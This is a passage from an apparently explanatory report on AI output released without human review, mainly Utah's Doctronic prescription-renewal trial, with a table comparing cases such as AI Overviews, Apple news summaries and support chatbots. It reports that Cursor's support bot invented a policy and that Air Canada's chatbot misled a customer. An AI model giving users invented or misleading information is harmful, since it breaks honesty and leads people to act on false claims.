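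In those five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the software didn't recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69% of the time and called it overly cautious 31% of the time.

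For every 1,000 requests, Doctronic's AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor questioned 65 of these, and both doctors questioned 22. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors, but that figure overstates agreement because a second doctor looked only at the cases the first had questioned. If second doctors had also checked the other 655 and questioned them at the same 9% rate, they would have questioned another 59.

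Agreement is also a weak measure of safety. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah presentation, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors can agree on a renewal and both be wrong if neither knows about a recent blood test.

An investigation by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER produced more results in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Reviewers raised safety concerns about 13 renewals in which both doctors disagreed with the AI. That is 0.6% of all requests, but more than 2% of completed renewals if all 13 were among them.

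Doctronic says there were no adverse events. Even if the company heard about every harm, 600 renewals without one would only put an upper bound of 0.5%, or one patient in 200, on the adverse event rate, by the rule of three. Since doctors checked most or all of these renewals before they went out, the bound wouldn't apply to the software working alone. The figures are the company's own, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing them for the state.

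An earlier state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. It also says the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. That gap is significant because the case for the trial is that people who can't easily get a renewal stop taking their medicine. The system refuses more than a quarter of requests, so it may help fewer of these people than its supporters expect.

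#### Missing records

Doctors disagree about whether the software has enough information to work alone. Patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, need periodic blood tests, as do those taking the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan. An article by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public sign that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and pointed out that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

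The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to patients' records, and compares the software's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without looking at the patient's notes, though the doctor could look at them if something seemed wrong. The state's presentation later listed improved requirements for health records among the changes to the trial.

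#### Liability

The agreement makes Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance, fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and it preserves patients' right to sue. However, the state's licensing division won't discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on renewals that the software authorised. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never reviewed it and faces few consequences if it is wrong, which removes much of the incentive to check that makes a signature useful.

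Nonalgorithmic, again citing Jaiswal and colleagues, reports that Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The agreement also excuses the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give it to the patient, who might need it to prove a claim. The state's presentation says the terms have been updated to clarify liability. Mello notes that courts haven't settled who is liable in such cases, mostly because few have been brought.

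The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the launch, and in April it called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the immediate safety concern but not the board's objection to removing the doctor later. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board with its own concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

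Utah has since approved three more health trials, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One lets Nolla Health's software prescribe eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a doctor reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The monthly sample is at least as large as Doctronic's, even though the likely side effects are only redness and peeling.

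### Where release held up

| Case | What stood in for a reviewer | Measured failure or harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | Filters, warnings, the user | No overall error rate; individual injuries | New models and filters; no review |
| Google AI Overviews | Automated systems, links | 9% wrong on SimpleQA | Google withdrew some summaries |
| Apple's news summaries | A small label | False headlines; no error rate | Suspended, then optional with a warning |
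| Grokipedia | Grok and readers' suggestions | More citations of unreliable sources than Wikipedia | No human review |
| Google Translate | The reader | 17.5% of medical instructions lost their meaning (2021) | Newer systems; no review |
| Kindle Translate | Automatic evaluation, author's preview | None published | No review announced at launch |
| Air Canada's chatbot | A link to the real policy | One customer misled; C$812.02 awarded | The airline had to pay |
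| Cursor's support bot | Nothing effective | Invented policy, cancellations | Labels on AI replies |
| Klarna's assistant | Hand-over to staff | Lower quality, according to its chief executive | More human staff |
| Doctronic | Doctors, with later sampling planned | 13 safety flags; no reported injuries | Two drugs removed |

The table makes unreviewed output look worse than it is, because people report failures more often than uneventful use. News outlets covered Cursor's invented policy, for example, but wouldn't cover a bot that correctly explains how to change a password. Some harm also goes unnoticed, as when a reader doesn't question a wrong search summary, so the lack of successes in the table doesn't prove that a system is safe.

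Releasing output without review worked best for narrow tasks. A support bot that answers questions about one company's refunds can draw on a short list of written policies. The company can also test most of the common questions in advance, which Google can't do for every possible search.

Errors also did less damage when someone could reverse them. Cursor refunded its customer, but a refund can't undo the effects of taking bromide for three months. A reader who misunderstands a translated news article has usually lost only a few minutes.

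Users were better off when they knew that a machine had produced the text and could judge it or ask a person instead. People who use Google Translate for the gist expect mistakes. BBC readers had less reason to expect them in an alert with the BBC's name on it, and Cursor's customer had no reason to doubt an email from Sam.

Quick correction also limited the harm, but only after somebody noticed the error. Cursor's users complained within hours because the false policy annoyed them. A patient whose prescription should have been stopped may feel well and be pleased to get it for $4, so the error could go unnoticed until the next blood test.
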